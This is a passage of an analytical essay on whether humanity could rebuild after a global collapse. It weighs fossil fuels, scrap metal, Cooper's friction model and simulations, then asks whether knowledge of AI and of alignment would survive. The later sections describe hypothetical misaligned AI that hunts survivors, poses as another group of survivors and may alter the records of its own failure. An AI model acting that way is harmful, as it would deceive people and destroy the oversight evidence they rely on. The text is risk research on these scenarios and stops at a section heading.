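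The 97% to 99.99% is therefore the chance that no asteroid, supervolcano or other natural disaster wipes out the survivors while they rebuild, assuming that nothing else can stop them. It leaves out wars, engineered diseases and any obstacle that might prevent recovery permanently. If there were a 20% chance of such an obstacle, the 97% would fall to about 77%. Rodriguez also tries a much more cautious limit on the natural risk, 1 in 14,000 a year, based only on the shorter history of *Homo sapiens*. With that limit, the pessimistic case gives only 32% to 93%.

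By the time she published the draft, Rodriguez considered it out of date. She had come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, chiefly because of extreme climate change. Warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years. Such a long delay would make even natural extinction risk significant. If recovery took 300,000 years on average, the formula would give a 74% chance of success with the lower extinction rate and about 4% with the higher one.

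### Optimists and sceptics

MacAskill puts the chance that humanity would eventually regain today's technology at well over 95%, even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people and left eight million alive. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience*, which draws on Rodriguez's work, puts it at about 90–97% after a nuclear disaster that killed between 90% and 99.99% of people, but warns that this could all be mistaken because so little research exists. These estimates agree partly because they have the same origins. Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's research, MacAskill advised her, and she and Dartnell both contributed to MacAskill's book.

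Some readers of the draft thought it was too pessimistic about how long recovery would take. One argued that survivors could reach roughly the level of ancient Athens within a century, and that Athenians with diagrams and wrecked machines to study could have industrialized in another century. That reader expected people who knew aeroplanes were possible to work hard to get them before their enemies did. Another reader suggested comparing survivors with poor countries that caught up quickly by copying rich ones, instead of with people who had to invent everything. That seems a better comparison for a society with libraries, although those countries could also buy machines and hire foreign engineers. In a 2021 conversation with Wiblin, Rodriguez gave a couple of thousand years as the longest likely recovery time.

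Other people are much less confident. Ord has heard estimates ranging from a 99.9% chance of recovery to a 90% chance of failure, and there is "very little actual information" on the question. *Irrecoverable collapse* challenges the usual assumption, which it traces to the philosopher Derek Parfit, that humanity would rebound even if only 1% survived. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after catastrophes, is fairly optimistic but lists several ways recovery could fail. A disease might destroy the grasses, the family that includes wheat, rice and maize and fed nearly every early civilization outside the Andes. The disaster might also leave people less willing to trust strangers.

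Rodriguez lists a food trap among the ways she could be wrong. People who know little about farming can feed only a small population. A small population produces few new ideas, and farmers who barely grow enough to eat won't risk a harvest on an experiment. She thinks books would get survivors out of this trap, since they would need to relearn old methods rather than invent new ones, but she worries that some essential skills may not be in the books.

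*Population After a Catastrophe* uses population models to argue that a full rebound is significantly less likely than most writers assume. Birth rates are already falling in much of the world, and a society that had just lost most of its people would have less time to solve the problem and fewer people to work on it. If a population has to grow by a factor *R*, at a rate *g* each year, the time it needs is

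years = ln *R* ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

After a 90% loss, the population would recover in about a century if it grew by 2.2% a year, the fastest the world's population has ever grown. At 1%, recovery would take around 230 years. Rodriguez describes 1% as typical of farming societies, but the world's population grew by well under 0.1% a year on average between the first farms and 1700. At 0.1%, recovery would take 2,300 years. However, settler populations with plenty of empty land have often grown much faster than 1%, and survivors who knew about clean water and germs would lose fewer children than early farmers did.

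If people kept having fewer than two children each, the population would never recover. One reader of Rodriguez's draft replies that such low birth rates wouldn't last, because the groups that have the most children would come to make up most of the population. That seems right over several centuries if some groups do have large families, but it is a weaker reply if there are few survivors and they need specialists soon.

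The sceptics have shown that recovery could fail, but none has identified an obstacle that would clearly stop every group of survivors. If hundreds of millions of people survived with most books intact and a climate fit for farming, it seems almost certain that they would farm again and very likely that they would rebuild industry, probably within centuries. The historical evidence hardly applies to a few hundred thousand people on a much hotter planet.

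### If an AI remains

An AI that survived the collapse would undermine several of these arguments. Rodriguez's calculation for 800 separate groups depends on their failing for different reasons. A drought in Chile doesn't harm people in Tasmania, but an AI that hunted people could reach both places, so having many groups would be little protection against it.

Survivors would also have to be more careful about finding one another. Rodriguez expects them to light beacons, use radios and gather in cities with supplies. An AI could watch the cities, listen to the radios and pose as another group of survivors. People who hid from it might remain in bands too small to keep their skills, or even to avoid inbreeding.

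Salvage would also be less useful. Rodriguez assumes survivors could freely use leftover machines, but a surviving AI might compete with them for generators, copper and dams, and people could not safely switch on the old computers.

The 97% to 99.99% estimate no longer holds, because it accounts only for natural risks. If recovery took 1,000 years on average and each year there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI ending the attempt for good, the formula would give a 50% chance of success, compared with 99.9% with natural risks alone.

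The early steps in Dartnell's sequence would be the least affected, because an AI that acted only to prevent a rival AI would have little reason to interfere until people were close to making chips.

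## Does each collapse leave less to rebuild with?

The first industrial societies burned coal from shallow seams, drew oil from shallow wells and smelted rich ores. People have since used up much of the most accessible deposits, so a second civilization would have to start with deeper fuel and poorer ores. It would also have billions of tonnes of refined metal lying in the ruins. Whether survivors would be better or worse off depends on the material and on how many centuries pass before they need it.

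### Coal and oil

In 1859 Edwin Drake struck oil in Pennsylvania about 21 metres down. Deposits like that are now rare. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* (Lall, 2015) summarizes an essay in which Dartnell says that people have already used the crude that was easiest to extract. The best remaining sites need advanced machinery. Slashdot's *Can Civilization Reboot Without Fossil Fuels?* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, since survivors would need modern industry to get the oil to rebuild it.

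Coal is much more plentiful. *Peak coal* puts the total mined at 309 billion tonnes, although the world has burned billions of tonnes a year since that figure was compiled. It cites two 2015 estimates of remaining reserves, 891 and 968 billion tonnes. A far more pessimistic estimate is that people will only ever mine 680 billion tonnes in total, which would leave 371 billion. At 50 million tonnes a year, about what Britain produced in 1850, even that would last more than 7,000 years.

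These totals don't show how much coal survivors could reach with picks and simple pumps. British miners began with shallow pits. From 1712, Newcomen's steam engines pumped water out of deeper ones, burning some of the coal they helped to raise. Survivors whose nearest coal was far below the water table would need pumps before they had coal to fuel them, though they could run the first pumps on wood.

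Rodriguez is optimistic because some very large coal deposits are close to the surface. In 2018 the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons of coal from an open pit, twice Britain's output in 1850. But the mine uses enormous machines to strip away the earth above the coal, and people with shovels would get only a tiny fraction as much. They could start on the coal that miners had already exposed. That would help people in Wyoming, but survivors in India or Germany would need pits of their own.

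How much coal survivors would have also depends on when the collapse happens. MacAskill once suggested buying coal mines to keep some of it in the ground for them. Halstead's *Should we buy coal mines?* (2022) concludes that this would be very expensive and often illegal. In a reply, a reader guesses that the world burns about 1% of its coal reserves a year, so a collapse in the next few decades would leave plenty. At that rate, most of the coal would remain after an AI catastrophe in the 2030s, unless an AI-driven industrial boom had burned it first.

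### Could industry restart without easy coal?

Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* points out that industry needs fuel mainly for heat, and that most of that heat now comes from fossil fuels. *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres* (2023), which is about life on other planets, argues that combustion is probably the most accessible way for any young civilization to begin rapid progress.

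Electricity is a poor substitute for fuel at first. Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit* points out that heat intense enough to melt a material tends to destroy the heater as well. This is a serious problem for an electric heater, but not for fuel, which is meant to be burned. Survivors with a dam could run lights, pumps and lathes long before they could run a cement kiln on electricity.

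Steel is a partial exception. Electric arc furnaces made 30.3% of the world's crude steel in 2025, according to EUWID's *Scrap use in global steel production rises in 2025* (2026). They can melt scrap by passing a very large current between it and carbon electrodes, which gradually burn away. A town with a dam and a scrapyard could make steel this way without coal if it could make the electrodes and control the current.

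Charcoal is the best-tested replacement. It burns hotter than coal and pollutes less, and Rodriguez says coal displaced it during the industrial revolution because coal was easier to get. Its main limitation is land. If a hectare of managed woodland yields one tonne of charcoal a year, a rough figure for a temperate climate, replacing Britain's 1850 coal output tonne for tonne would take 50 million hectares, more than twice the area of Great Britain. A world that had lost most of its people would have woodland to spare. But charcoal crumbles when transported long distances, so it would suit many small ironworks better than a few large ones.

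Writers disagree about how much this matters. Dartnell thinks an industrial civilization could "maybe" arise without fossil fuels, but with extreme difficulty, and that its best chance would be to combine wood fuel with renewable electricity. Rodriguez thinks survivors would have more than enough energy for one recovery and perhaps a few, but she is much less sure there would be enough for many. *Irrecoverable collapse* treats the easily extracted fuels as a one-time supply that people have already used up. Its author doesn't know whether charcoal could replace them.

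MacAskill estimates at least a 95% chance of recovery, assuming today's natural resources. In a note that Cooper quotes, he lowers this to less than 90% if people have used up the accessible fossil fuels. The reader who replied to Halstead guesses that a collapse would have about a 5% chance of permanently ending industry, and that doubling the available fossil fuel would lower this only to 4.75%.

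No society has industrialized without coal, so none of these figures comes from an actual case. Charcoal ironmaking and water-powered factories do work, but the stronger worry is that a society dependent on woodland might have railways and machine tools and still take centuries to make enough steel and cement for everything else.

### Ores and phosphorus

Known copper reserves are a poor guide to when copper will run out, because they can grow even as companies mine them. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, a summary from the US Geological Survey, puts reserves at 980 million tonnes and mine production at 23 million tonnes a year, or about 43 years' supply. ICSG's *Long Term Availability of Copper*, from an international group that studies the copper market, says that reserves have averaged 38 years' supply since 1960. From 2000 to 2022, companies mined 396 million tonnes while reserves grew by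 457 million.

Reserves are the deposits that people can mine at a profit, so they grow partly because mining technology improves. Survivors would have lost that technology, and a deposit that is profitable with giant trucks and chemical plants may be useless to someone with a pickaxe. Mining.com's *Acid test* reports that the average copper content of copper ore has fallen 40% since 1991, so a miner must dig about 1.7 times as much rock as in 1991 to get a tonne of copper. Aluminium can replace copper in power cables, but making it from ore takes a great deal of electricity.

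Phosphorus is harder to replace, because crops can't grow without it. In *Phosphate Rock*, also from the US Geological Survey, Jasinski (2026) puts reserves at 73 billion tonnes and annual production at 250 million, almost 300 years' supply. Total resources, including rock that nobody can yet mine profitably, exceed 300 billion tonnes. If two billion survivors used as much per person as people do now, the reserves alone would last over a thousand years.

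Morocco has 50 billion of the 73 billion tonnes of rock, so many survivors would need ships and a trading partner there. Jasinski also reports that producers in Florida already face shrinking reserves and lower-grade rock. Much of the phosphorus farmers use washes off fields or leaves cities in sewage and ends up in the sea, where it is too dilute to recover. Bones and manure could keep small farms going. Cooper once suggested that reserves would probably run out around the second or third rebuilding, which is plausible only if each civilization grew about as large as ours.

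Sulphur would also be harder to get than it was the first time, because people have already mined most of the easily reached volcanic deposits. Getting it from pyrite instead takes more chemistry.

### The metal in the ruins

A ruined city is a far richer source of metal than most mines. *Metal Stocks in Society report*, an article about a study by a United Nations panel, reports about 50 kilograms of copper and more than two tonnes of iron above ground per person. The study dates from 2010, when the world had about seven billion people, so the totals were roughly 350 million tonnes of copper and 14 billion tonnes of iron. Two billion survivors would have about 175 kilograms of copper and seven tonnes of iron each.

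For comparison, the world made 189 million tonnes of steel in 1950, according to Worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026). The iron above ground in 2010 could have supplied production at that rate for more than 70 years, and there is more now. Most of it is in rich countries, so it would help survivors least in places that had never built much.

Scrap also saves fuel, because remelting metal takes less energy than extracting it from ore, especially for aluminium. But today's recycling industry is a misleading model for salvage. Scrap supplies about 30% of America's copper, and according to Flanagan, most of this is clean factory waste. Only about 160,000 tonnes a year comes from things people have used and thrown away, which is what survivors would collect.

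Sources disagree about how long the metal would last. Cooper suggests that much of it would corrode into thinly scattered particles within perhaps 500 years. He takes the figure from Alan Weisman's *The World Without Us*, but the passage he quotes describes aluminium dishwasher parts and steel pans still lying in the forest after 500 years. Rodriguez expects some iron and steel objects to last for thousands of years. Both could be right about different objects, since thin sheet steel in a wet climate would rust away much sooner than a thick beam in a desert, and copper corrodes slowly in most places.

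Using the metal would also use it up. Cooper assumes that each round of recycling loses 5%, and that a society short of ore would recycle its metal about every ten years. The share left after *n* rounds would be

share left = 0.95^*n*

After 13 rounds, or 130 years, about half the metal would remain, so Cooper is slightly too pessimistic in saying that most would be gone by then. Only about 36% would remain after 200 years. The ten-year interval between rounds matters more than this difference. If people kept their tools and wires for 30 years, losing half the metal would take about 400 years. Much of the lost metal would end up in slag, the waste from a furnace, and people could recover some of it with more energy.

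The amount left to salvage would also depend on what caused the collapse. A runaway machine economy might leave the most metal, but also the deepest mines and the least coal.

### Cooper's friction model

Cooper has tried to estimate how shortages would affect a civilization's chance of getting safely through the time of perils. His first attempt used Markov chains, models in which a civilization moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its present state. The states ranged from extinction and bare survival, through preindustrial society, industrial society and the time of perils, to settlements on other planets and around other stars.

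He made three versions. In the simplest, a civilization's chances at any stage don't depend on how many collapses came before. In the second, those chances change with each collapse, so a fifth industrial revolution can be less likely than a second. The third also follows the time of perils year by year, so an economic depression that delays progress by ten years adds ten more years in which a catastrophe could happen.

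If the second version is right and each collapse badly damages the next civilization's chances, humanity has only a few good attempts, and saving resources for later ones may help more than speeding up recovery. Cooper thought the first rebuilding would probably still have coal, while later ones might not have any worth using. He also noted that waiting 10,000 years could be better than waiting 500, because forests would regrow and the excess carbon dioxide would leave the air. Five hundred years might be a particularly bad interval, because much of the scrap would be gone and the climate would still be warm.

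His 2025 essay, *fruit picking as an existential risk*, replaces the chains with one formula. If *r* is the probability of a collapse in any year, and the time of perils lasts *N* years, then

P(getting through) = (1 − *r*)^*N*

Scarcity makes progress slower, so it lengthens the time of perils. Cooper calls the multiplier "friction". If friction is *f* and increases with every collapse, the *k*th civilization has a chance of

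P(getting through) = (1 − *r*)^(*N* × *f*^(*k*−1))

In his most optimistic case, the risk is 0.1% a year and the time of perils lasts 120 years. Our civilization has survived 80 of those years since 1945, so it has a 96% chance of surviving the remaining 40 (0.999^40). With friction of 1.4 (the square root of 2), the next civilization would need about 170 years and have an 84% chance of surviving them. With friction of 16, it would need 1,920 years and its chance would be 15%.

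But the next civilization would do worse than ours even if nothing were scarce, because it would have to survive all 120 years. Its chance of doing so would be 0.999^120, or 89%. With friction of 1.4, starting the 120 years over accounts for about seven of the twelve percentage points lost, and scarcity accounts for the other five. With friction of 16, scarcity accounts for nearly all of the loss.

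The table applies the formula to Cooper's three levels of risk.

| Annual risk | Our civilization, 40 years left | Next one, no friction | Friction 1.4 | Friction 4 | Friction 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 89% | 84% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.3% | 89% | 70% | 60% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1.6% | 52% | 14% | 6% | Under 0.1% | Effectively 0 |

(Cooper's table gives 87% instead of 89% for our civilization at a yearly risk of 0.3%, probably by mistake.) The higher the yearly risk, the more a restart would lower the chance, even without the effects of scarcity. At a yearly risk of 1.6%, the restart alone would lower it from 52% to 14%.

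Cooper also uses the formula to compare a collapse with extinction, which would reduce humanity's chance of success to zero. In his optimistic case, a collapse followed by friction of 16 would remove about 85% of that chance, and one followed by friction of 1.4 would remove about 12%. These figures assume that survivors rebuild, and they ignore any third attempt.

The inputs are very rough, as Cooper admits. He got the 120 years by doubling Elon Musk's estimate of how long a Mars colony would take. For the two lower risks, he added up published estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI. He based the highest mainly on Cold War near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. Cooper combined a few such cases and estimated a 35% chance that the world would have avoided nuclear war since 1945, which implies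 a risk of 1.3% a year. He raised this to 1.6% to allow for other dangers.

Friction is the least certain input, and Cooper says it is hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude. He based his values loosely on how much energy different sources return for the energy put into them. A value of 1.4 describes a world with one main shortage that isn't too severe. At 16, a society might have to get most of its energy from solar power no more efficient than today's, or cope with several shortages that worsen each other.

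Mild friction would also take longer to accumulate than Cooper's tables suggest. Their captions equate the fifth civilization at a friction of 1.4 with the second at 16. By his own rule, the fifth would face a friction of only 4, and friction would not reach 16 until the ninth. It would have to double at every collapse to reach 16 by the fifth.

### Would scarcity really make the time of perils longer?

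Cooper illustrates his argument with people who pick apples from a very tall tree and need longer ladders as the lower branches empty. If their civilization falls, the next one will start with short ladders when only the higher branches still have apples. Michael Dickens, a reader, objected that this explains why survivors might fail to rebuild the ladders, but not why they would be in danger afterward. Cooper agreed that this was a good point.

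The objection is serious for the model. Coal matters most at the start of industrialization, but Cooper's model starts counting time only when a civilization can destroy itself. A society with atomic bombs would probably already have large dams and electric furnaces, and might soon have nuclear power. It could still be poorer than ours was at the same stage, since it would need more labour for every tonne of copper and every unit of energy. But a friction of 16 would mean taking 160 years over each step that took us ten, which is hard to believe unless several shortages came at once.

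The formula also assumes that danger builds up every year. That seems right for nuclear war, because someone might launch the missiles for as long as they stay on alert, but less right for dangers that come with a new invention. If the main danger is building the first superintelligence, a slower society would face it no more often than a fast one and would have longer to prepare. Another reader pointed out that scarcity might change the yearly risk. People who had to live on renewable resources might become more careful, or they might inherit working nuclear weapons long before they could make their own.

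Rodriguez and Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, have informally suggested that later civilizations might develop as easily as ours did, or more easily, because they could salvage what we left behind. Cooper replies that salvage is a one-time gain, while resources become harder to obtain with every collapse. The supply of salvage would also shrink quickly if rebuilding took more than a few centuries. A mine has all its ore in one place, so people can build a railway to it, but they might have to gather scrap over hundreds of miles.

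This reply works much better for the fifth civilization than for the second. The first people to rebuild would have all the salvageable material, and if they started within a century or two, most of it would still be usable. Gathering it might also be easier than Cooper suggests, since so much metal is in cities, often beside railways and harbours. The argument from salvage is weakest for fuel and phosphorus, because nobody could salvage burned coal or recover the phosphorus in the sea.

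So friction seems more likely to be close to 1 than to be 16 for a single rebuilding soon after a collapse, and it could even be below 1 for metals. Values of 4 or more become plausible after several collapses, or after one collapse followed by a long dark age on a hotter planet.

Cooper accepts that his argument would be irrelevant if advanced AI arrived within about ten years and either killed everyone or solved all our other problems. The argument would still matter if AI only caused society to collapse, for instance by triggering a nuclear launch or shutting down communications.

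### Simulating a thousand years of collapse

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated repeated collapse. They took ten possible futures from Haqq-Misra and colleagues' *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) and ran each one 200 times over 1,000 years, varying most of the numbers slightly between runs.

Each simulated civilization's technology rises by a fixed amount every year, while its stock of resources falls by a fixed amount. The civilization collapses when its resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology and lies dormant for some decades. After that, it regains a fraction of its original resources and starts growing again.

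The "Ouroboros" scenario is simple enough to work out by hand. A civilization starts with 800 units of resources, uses 1.3 a year and faces no random disasters. After each collapse it is dormant for 70 years and then gets back 35% of the original stock, or 280 units. The first stock lasts about 615 years (800 ÷ 1.3), and each refill lasts about 215 (280 ÷ 1.3).

| Years | State | Resources at the start |
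|---|---|---|
| 0–615 | Active | 800 |
| 615–685 | Dormant | 0 |
| 685–901 | Active | 280 |
| 901–971 | Dormant | 0 |
| 971–1,000 | Active | 280 |

The civilization is active for about 860 of the 1,000 years, or 86%. The average over the 200 runs was 87%. The percentage is high largely because the first period is long. In later cycles, the civilization would be active for only 215 of every 285 years, or about 75%.

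Across the ten scenarios, civilizations were active between 38% and 100% of the time. The two at 100%, "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden", use up no resources and face no disasters, so they could not collapse. A third scenario avoided collapse in about two-thirds of its runs, and the other seven collapsed in every run. "Living with the Land" was active least, at 38%. It uses its resources fastest, and after each collapse it waits 100 years and then recovers only enough resources to last another 24 years.

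Blanco and colleagues chose these parameters to fit the story of each scenario rather than measuring them. They took the rates of technological growth from the earlier study and reasoned out the rest, for example by assuming that societies ruled by a few people recover more slowly. The results therefore show what follows from these assumptions and are not evidence that a real civilization would be active 38% or 87% of the time.

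One scenario, "Restoration", represents a society already rebuilding after an earlier collapse. It begins with half of Ouroboros's resources and uses them slightly faster. On average, its first collapse came after 223 years, it collapsed about seven or eight times in all, and it was active 57% of the time. These results follow almost directly from the assumption that survivors start with 400 units of resources and use 1.5 a year, so they are weak grounds for a grim forecast.

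The researchers also varied the inputs one at a time. The size of the refill and the rate of resource use usually mattered most, and small changes near certain thresholds had large effects. They conclude that using fewer resources may do at least as much to prevent collapse as reducing the risk of disasters. The exception was the "Sword of Damocles" scenario, in which the yearly chance of a disaster, whether from misaligned AI or another danger, is 0.5%.

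The model fits an AI catastrophe poorly, though, because every simulated collapse empties the stock, whatever caused it. Suppose an AI brought down the Sword of Damocles civilization after 100 years, when it still had 1,500 of its 1,600 units. The simulation would remove all 1,500 and give back 400 after 50 years. But a real AI that wrecked the power grid would leave the coal and copper in the ground.

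A civilization also counts as "active" whenever some resources remain, even if it hasn't recovered. In Ouroboros, technology rises to 1.92 times its starting level before the first collapse, which leaves 60% of it. When the society becomes active again 70 years later, it is therefore about 15% more advanced than at the start of the simulation. In other scenarios technology falls much further, but this doesn't affect how long the civilization stays active.

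Scarcity also does not build up in the simulation as it does in Cooper's model. Every refill in Ouroboros is 35% of the original stock, so the tenth would last as long as the first. If each refill were 35% of the previous one, the active periods would last 615, 215, 75 and 26 years. Forests and soil can recover roughly as the simulation assumes, but coal and rich ore would not come back between civilizations.

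## Would the knowledge of how to build AI, and how to make it safe, survive?

A society that regained steel, electricity and chemistry could still lack the knowledge to build advanced AI, or could know how to build it but not how to align it. MacAskill expects a severe collapse to destroy most alignment knowledge unless people take special steps to preserve it. The files would decay, the machines that read them would fail, and most of the few people who understood them would die. Several of his readers think much more would survive.

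### Files and the machines that read them

Most AI research exists as computer files, such as papers, programs, laboratory notes and the weights of trained models (the billions of numbers a model acquires during training). Many of these files are on solid-state drives, which hold data as electric charge in tiny cells. *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017) identifies leaking charge as the main source of errors in this kind of memory. As a cell loses charge, its voltage drifts until the drive misreads its data.

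Industry standards require a data-centre SSD to keep its data for only three months without power at 40°C, according to IBM's *Potential for SSD data loss after extended shutdown*. Consumer drives must keep theirs for a year at 30°C, according to Curtiss-Wright's *The Effects of Extended Temperatures on Flash Endurance and Data Retention*. The stored charge leaks exponentially faster as the temperature rises, so a drive in a cool cellar should keep its data much longer than one in a hot warehouse.

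Real drives often do better than these minimums. Tom's Hardware's *Unpowered SSD endurance investigation finds severe data loss and performance issues* reports a small test in which a barely used SSD was intact after two years without power. Another had four corrupt files, but the tester had first written more than four times its rated lifetime's worth of data to it. Tom's Hardware's *Unpowered SSD data retention test shows promising results after six years* reports no corruption on a set of USB sticks. Hard disks, which store data magnetically, can last longer still, though their moving parts may seize. TechSpot reports that the storage company Iron Mountain can still read about four in five of the music industry's hard disks from the 1990s. Many of those disks were kept in proper archives, and few drives would have that protection after a collapse.

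A file can also outlast any single drive if people keep copying it. One of MacAskill's readers makes this point and notes that copying a few gigabytes of papers is almost free. Even abandoned copies improve the odds. If each of *n* copies has a probability *s* of being readable when someone finds it, and the copies fail independently, then

P(at least one survives) = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

If 1,000 copies of a paper each have a 1% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 99.996%. Drives of the same type in the same climate don't fail independently, so the true chance would be lower, but a well-known paper is on far more than 1,000 computers. An AI company's unpublished methods might be stored in only a few data centres, and people fighting an AI might destroy those first. After such a war, survivors might also smash any drive they found, in case it held a dormant copy of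 the AI.

Old files can't be read without working computers. MacAskill points out that capacitors dry out and solder joints crack, that programs depend on particular operating systems and drivers, and that some equipment has to check its licence online before it will run. He thinks survivors would have very little chance of simply switching an old AI back on after decades. Research papers are much easier to rescue than models, because anyone with one working computer and a printer can print them. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the best freely downloadable models at about one terabyte. At one byte per character and 3,000 characters per page, printing them would take more than 300 million pages.

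*Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* proposes preparing in advance by archiving alignment research and setting up refuges where researchers could continue it.

### What the specialists know

In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first American atomic bomb. Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, attribute part of the delay to tacit knowledge, which the Soviet engineers had to develop for themselves. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though some British scientists had worked on the American project.

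The United States later lost some of this know-how. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the American government's auditors, describes problems with Fogbank, a material needed to refurbish one type of warhead. The responsible agency no longer had the knowledge, staff or facilities to make it. These problems cost $69 million and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year. The agency eventually managed to make Fogbank again and, in a reply quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, described the new material as at least as good as the old.

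In all three cases, lost or missing know-how caused delays of years rather than centuries. But these countries had working industries, or could rebuild them quickly, and they had experts in related fields. Mackenzie and Spinardi expect textbook physics to survive only "short of social catastrophe".

Few people specialize in AI alignment. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical AI safety. If a collapse killed three-quarters of humanity at random, about 150 of the technical researchers would survive. If it killed 99%, about six would. The real numbers could be lower because many of these people live in large cities, where death rates might be higher. The survivors would know things that papers often leave out, such as which training methods failed and what a strange result usually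 meant.

The people who can advance AI are also a small group, as Barnett notes. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes them moving constantly between the leading companies, which probably spreads know-how among those companies but not much beyond them. But a great many programmers and students can train a small neural network, so far more people have basic AI knowledge than alignment knowledge.

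All the surviving specialists would be dead within a lifetime. They could train apprentices, but the apprentices would need computers to practise on. If industry took a century to return, anything the specialists had not written down would probably be gone.

### Could the key ideas fit in a small book?

Another of MacAskill's readers argues that the most important ideas behind AI would fit in a small book, if people were willing to work out the details again. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. It examines why developers in 2023 needed much less computing power than their predecessors to train a language model to a given standard.

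Together, the improvements they examined reduced the computing needed about 3,360-fold. Developers got a 352-fold reduction by replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind modern language models. They got another 3.7-fold reduction from a better rule for spending a computing budget, which is to increase the size of the model and the amount of training text in equal proportion. Because such gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale:

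ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Two ideas that would fit in a book account for 88% of the progress that could be explained, although this figure is an extrapolation from experiments on very small models.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) also finds that companies' secrets matter less than one might expect. It analysed 809 language models released up to March 2025. Computing power explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models, and the computing used to train them grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period. Technical progress shared across the industry helped only as much as a 7.5-fold increase in computing would have.

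A society with the book and enough computers might therefore do without most of the lost tricks, but it would waste a lot of computing. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, some models used their computing about 40 times more efficiently than others, possibly because of experimentation and fine-tuning. Beginners might stay at the bottom of that range for years. They would also need an enormous amount of digital text, and if the internet was gone, they would have to scan library books.

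Putz, who also replied to MacAskill, argues that a rebuilding society would have a huge economic incentive to study the one before it. Many of today's richest people foresaw an important technology early, and anyone who could read the old records would know which technologies were going to work. An investor with a history of the 2020s could put money into neural networks decades before they became profitable. Putz thinks people would go to great lengths to get such knowledge, including deciphering old hard drives.

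That argument works better for AI in general than for alignment. Investors would pay to learn what to build and how to make it useful. They would also pay for the alignment methods that make AI more useful, but a paper on detecting an AI's hidden aims might interest only a few historians.

### Why the balance matters more than the total

If a collapse set back AI and alignment equally, people would later face roughly the same problem as before. They would be worse off if they recovered the means to build dangerous AI long before they learned to control it. One reader therefore suggests comparing the loss of alignment knowledge with the loss of AI knowledge, rather than measuring the loss of alignment knowledge alone.

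Let *C* be the year in which a rebuilt society has enough computing power for dangerous AI, *K* the year in which it knows how to build it, and *S* the year in which it knows how to make it safe. People can build dangerous AI once they have both the computing power and the knowledge, so

unprotected years = *S* − max(*C*, *K*)

if that number is positive. Suppose, with invented dates, that enough computing power arrives 150 years after the collapse. If people have to rediscover everything, they might learn to build AI in year 170 and to align it in year 190, which leaves 20 unprotected years. If books on AI survive but books on alignment don't, they know how to build AI by year 30 and can do so in year 150. The unprotected period grows to 40 years.

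But people who understood AI from year 30 could also spend 120 years thinking about how to control it. If that brought alignment forward to year 140, there would be no unprotected years. For this reason, the same reader came to suspect that keeping AI knowledge might do more good than harm if people were held back by a lack of computing power. It is uncertain how much they could learn without powerful computers. They could develop theory and experiment on small models, but some kinds of dangerous behaviour may appear only in capable ones.

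| What survives | When people could build dangerous AI | Prospects for making it safe |
|---|---|---|
| AI and alignment knowledge | As soon as they have the computing power | A head start, if the old methods work |
| Neither | Once they have the computing power and have rediscovered the ideas | Much the same problem as the first time |
| Only AI knowledge | As soon as they have the computing power | Poor if computing returns quickly; better if they use a long wait to study alignment |
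| Only alignment knowledge | Once they have the computing power and have rediscovered the ideas | Good if the methods work, but hard to test them without AI |

Alignment knowledge probably could not survive alone, because alignment papers describe the systems that their methods are meant to control. Someone who understood a paper on training a language model to be honest would also learn a good deal about training language models. After a severe collapse, it seems most likely that people would keep most of the basic ideas about AI but much less of what they knew about alignment.

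### Rediscovering methods that failed

People who had lost the old alignment methods might invent them again. Let *a* be the chance that a method survives, and *b* the chance that people who have lost it rediscover it by the time they can build capable AI. The chance that they have it when they need it is then

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *b*

If *a* is only 10% but *b* is 70%, the total is 73%, so most of the hope comes from rediscovery.

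One reader of MacAskill's essay thinks that the more alignment methods resemble the methods that make AI capable, the more likely a society is to rediscover them. For example, developers use reinforcement learning to teach an AI to solve problems by rewarding successful attempts. They also use it to make an AI more helpful and less harmful, by having people compare its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. A society that had discovered the first use would probably soon try the second. It might take much longer to invent alignment methods that didn't also improve the product.

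After an AI-caused collapse, the safety methods in the archives might be the ones that had failed. MacAskill is mainly concerned with disasters that happen after people have built an aligned superintelligence, so the archives lost in his scenario would contain a solution to alignment. If misaligned AI had caused the collapse, the archives would contain papers by people who had not found one. Some would report good results, because the methods had worked in tests before they failed. Survivors who trusted those papers could be in more danger than those who had never read them.

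Survivors would need to know what caused the catastrophe to judge whether the alignment methods had failed. If someone had used an obedient AI to design a plague, the methods might have worked perfectly, and the failure would have been in deciding who could use the AI. If a company had skipped its own safety checks, the methods might still be sound.

The best evidence of what went wrong would be the records of the AI's last months of training and use. A good account of the failure could be more useful than a library of earlier papers, because people would learn from it which approach not to rely on. But the records would be among the newest and least copied files in the world, and some would be in data centres that people had bombed or cut off. A misaligned AI might also have altered them.

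### Why computing power may return last

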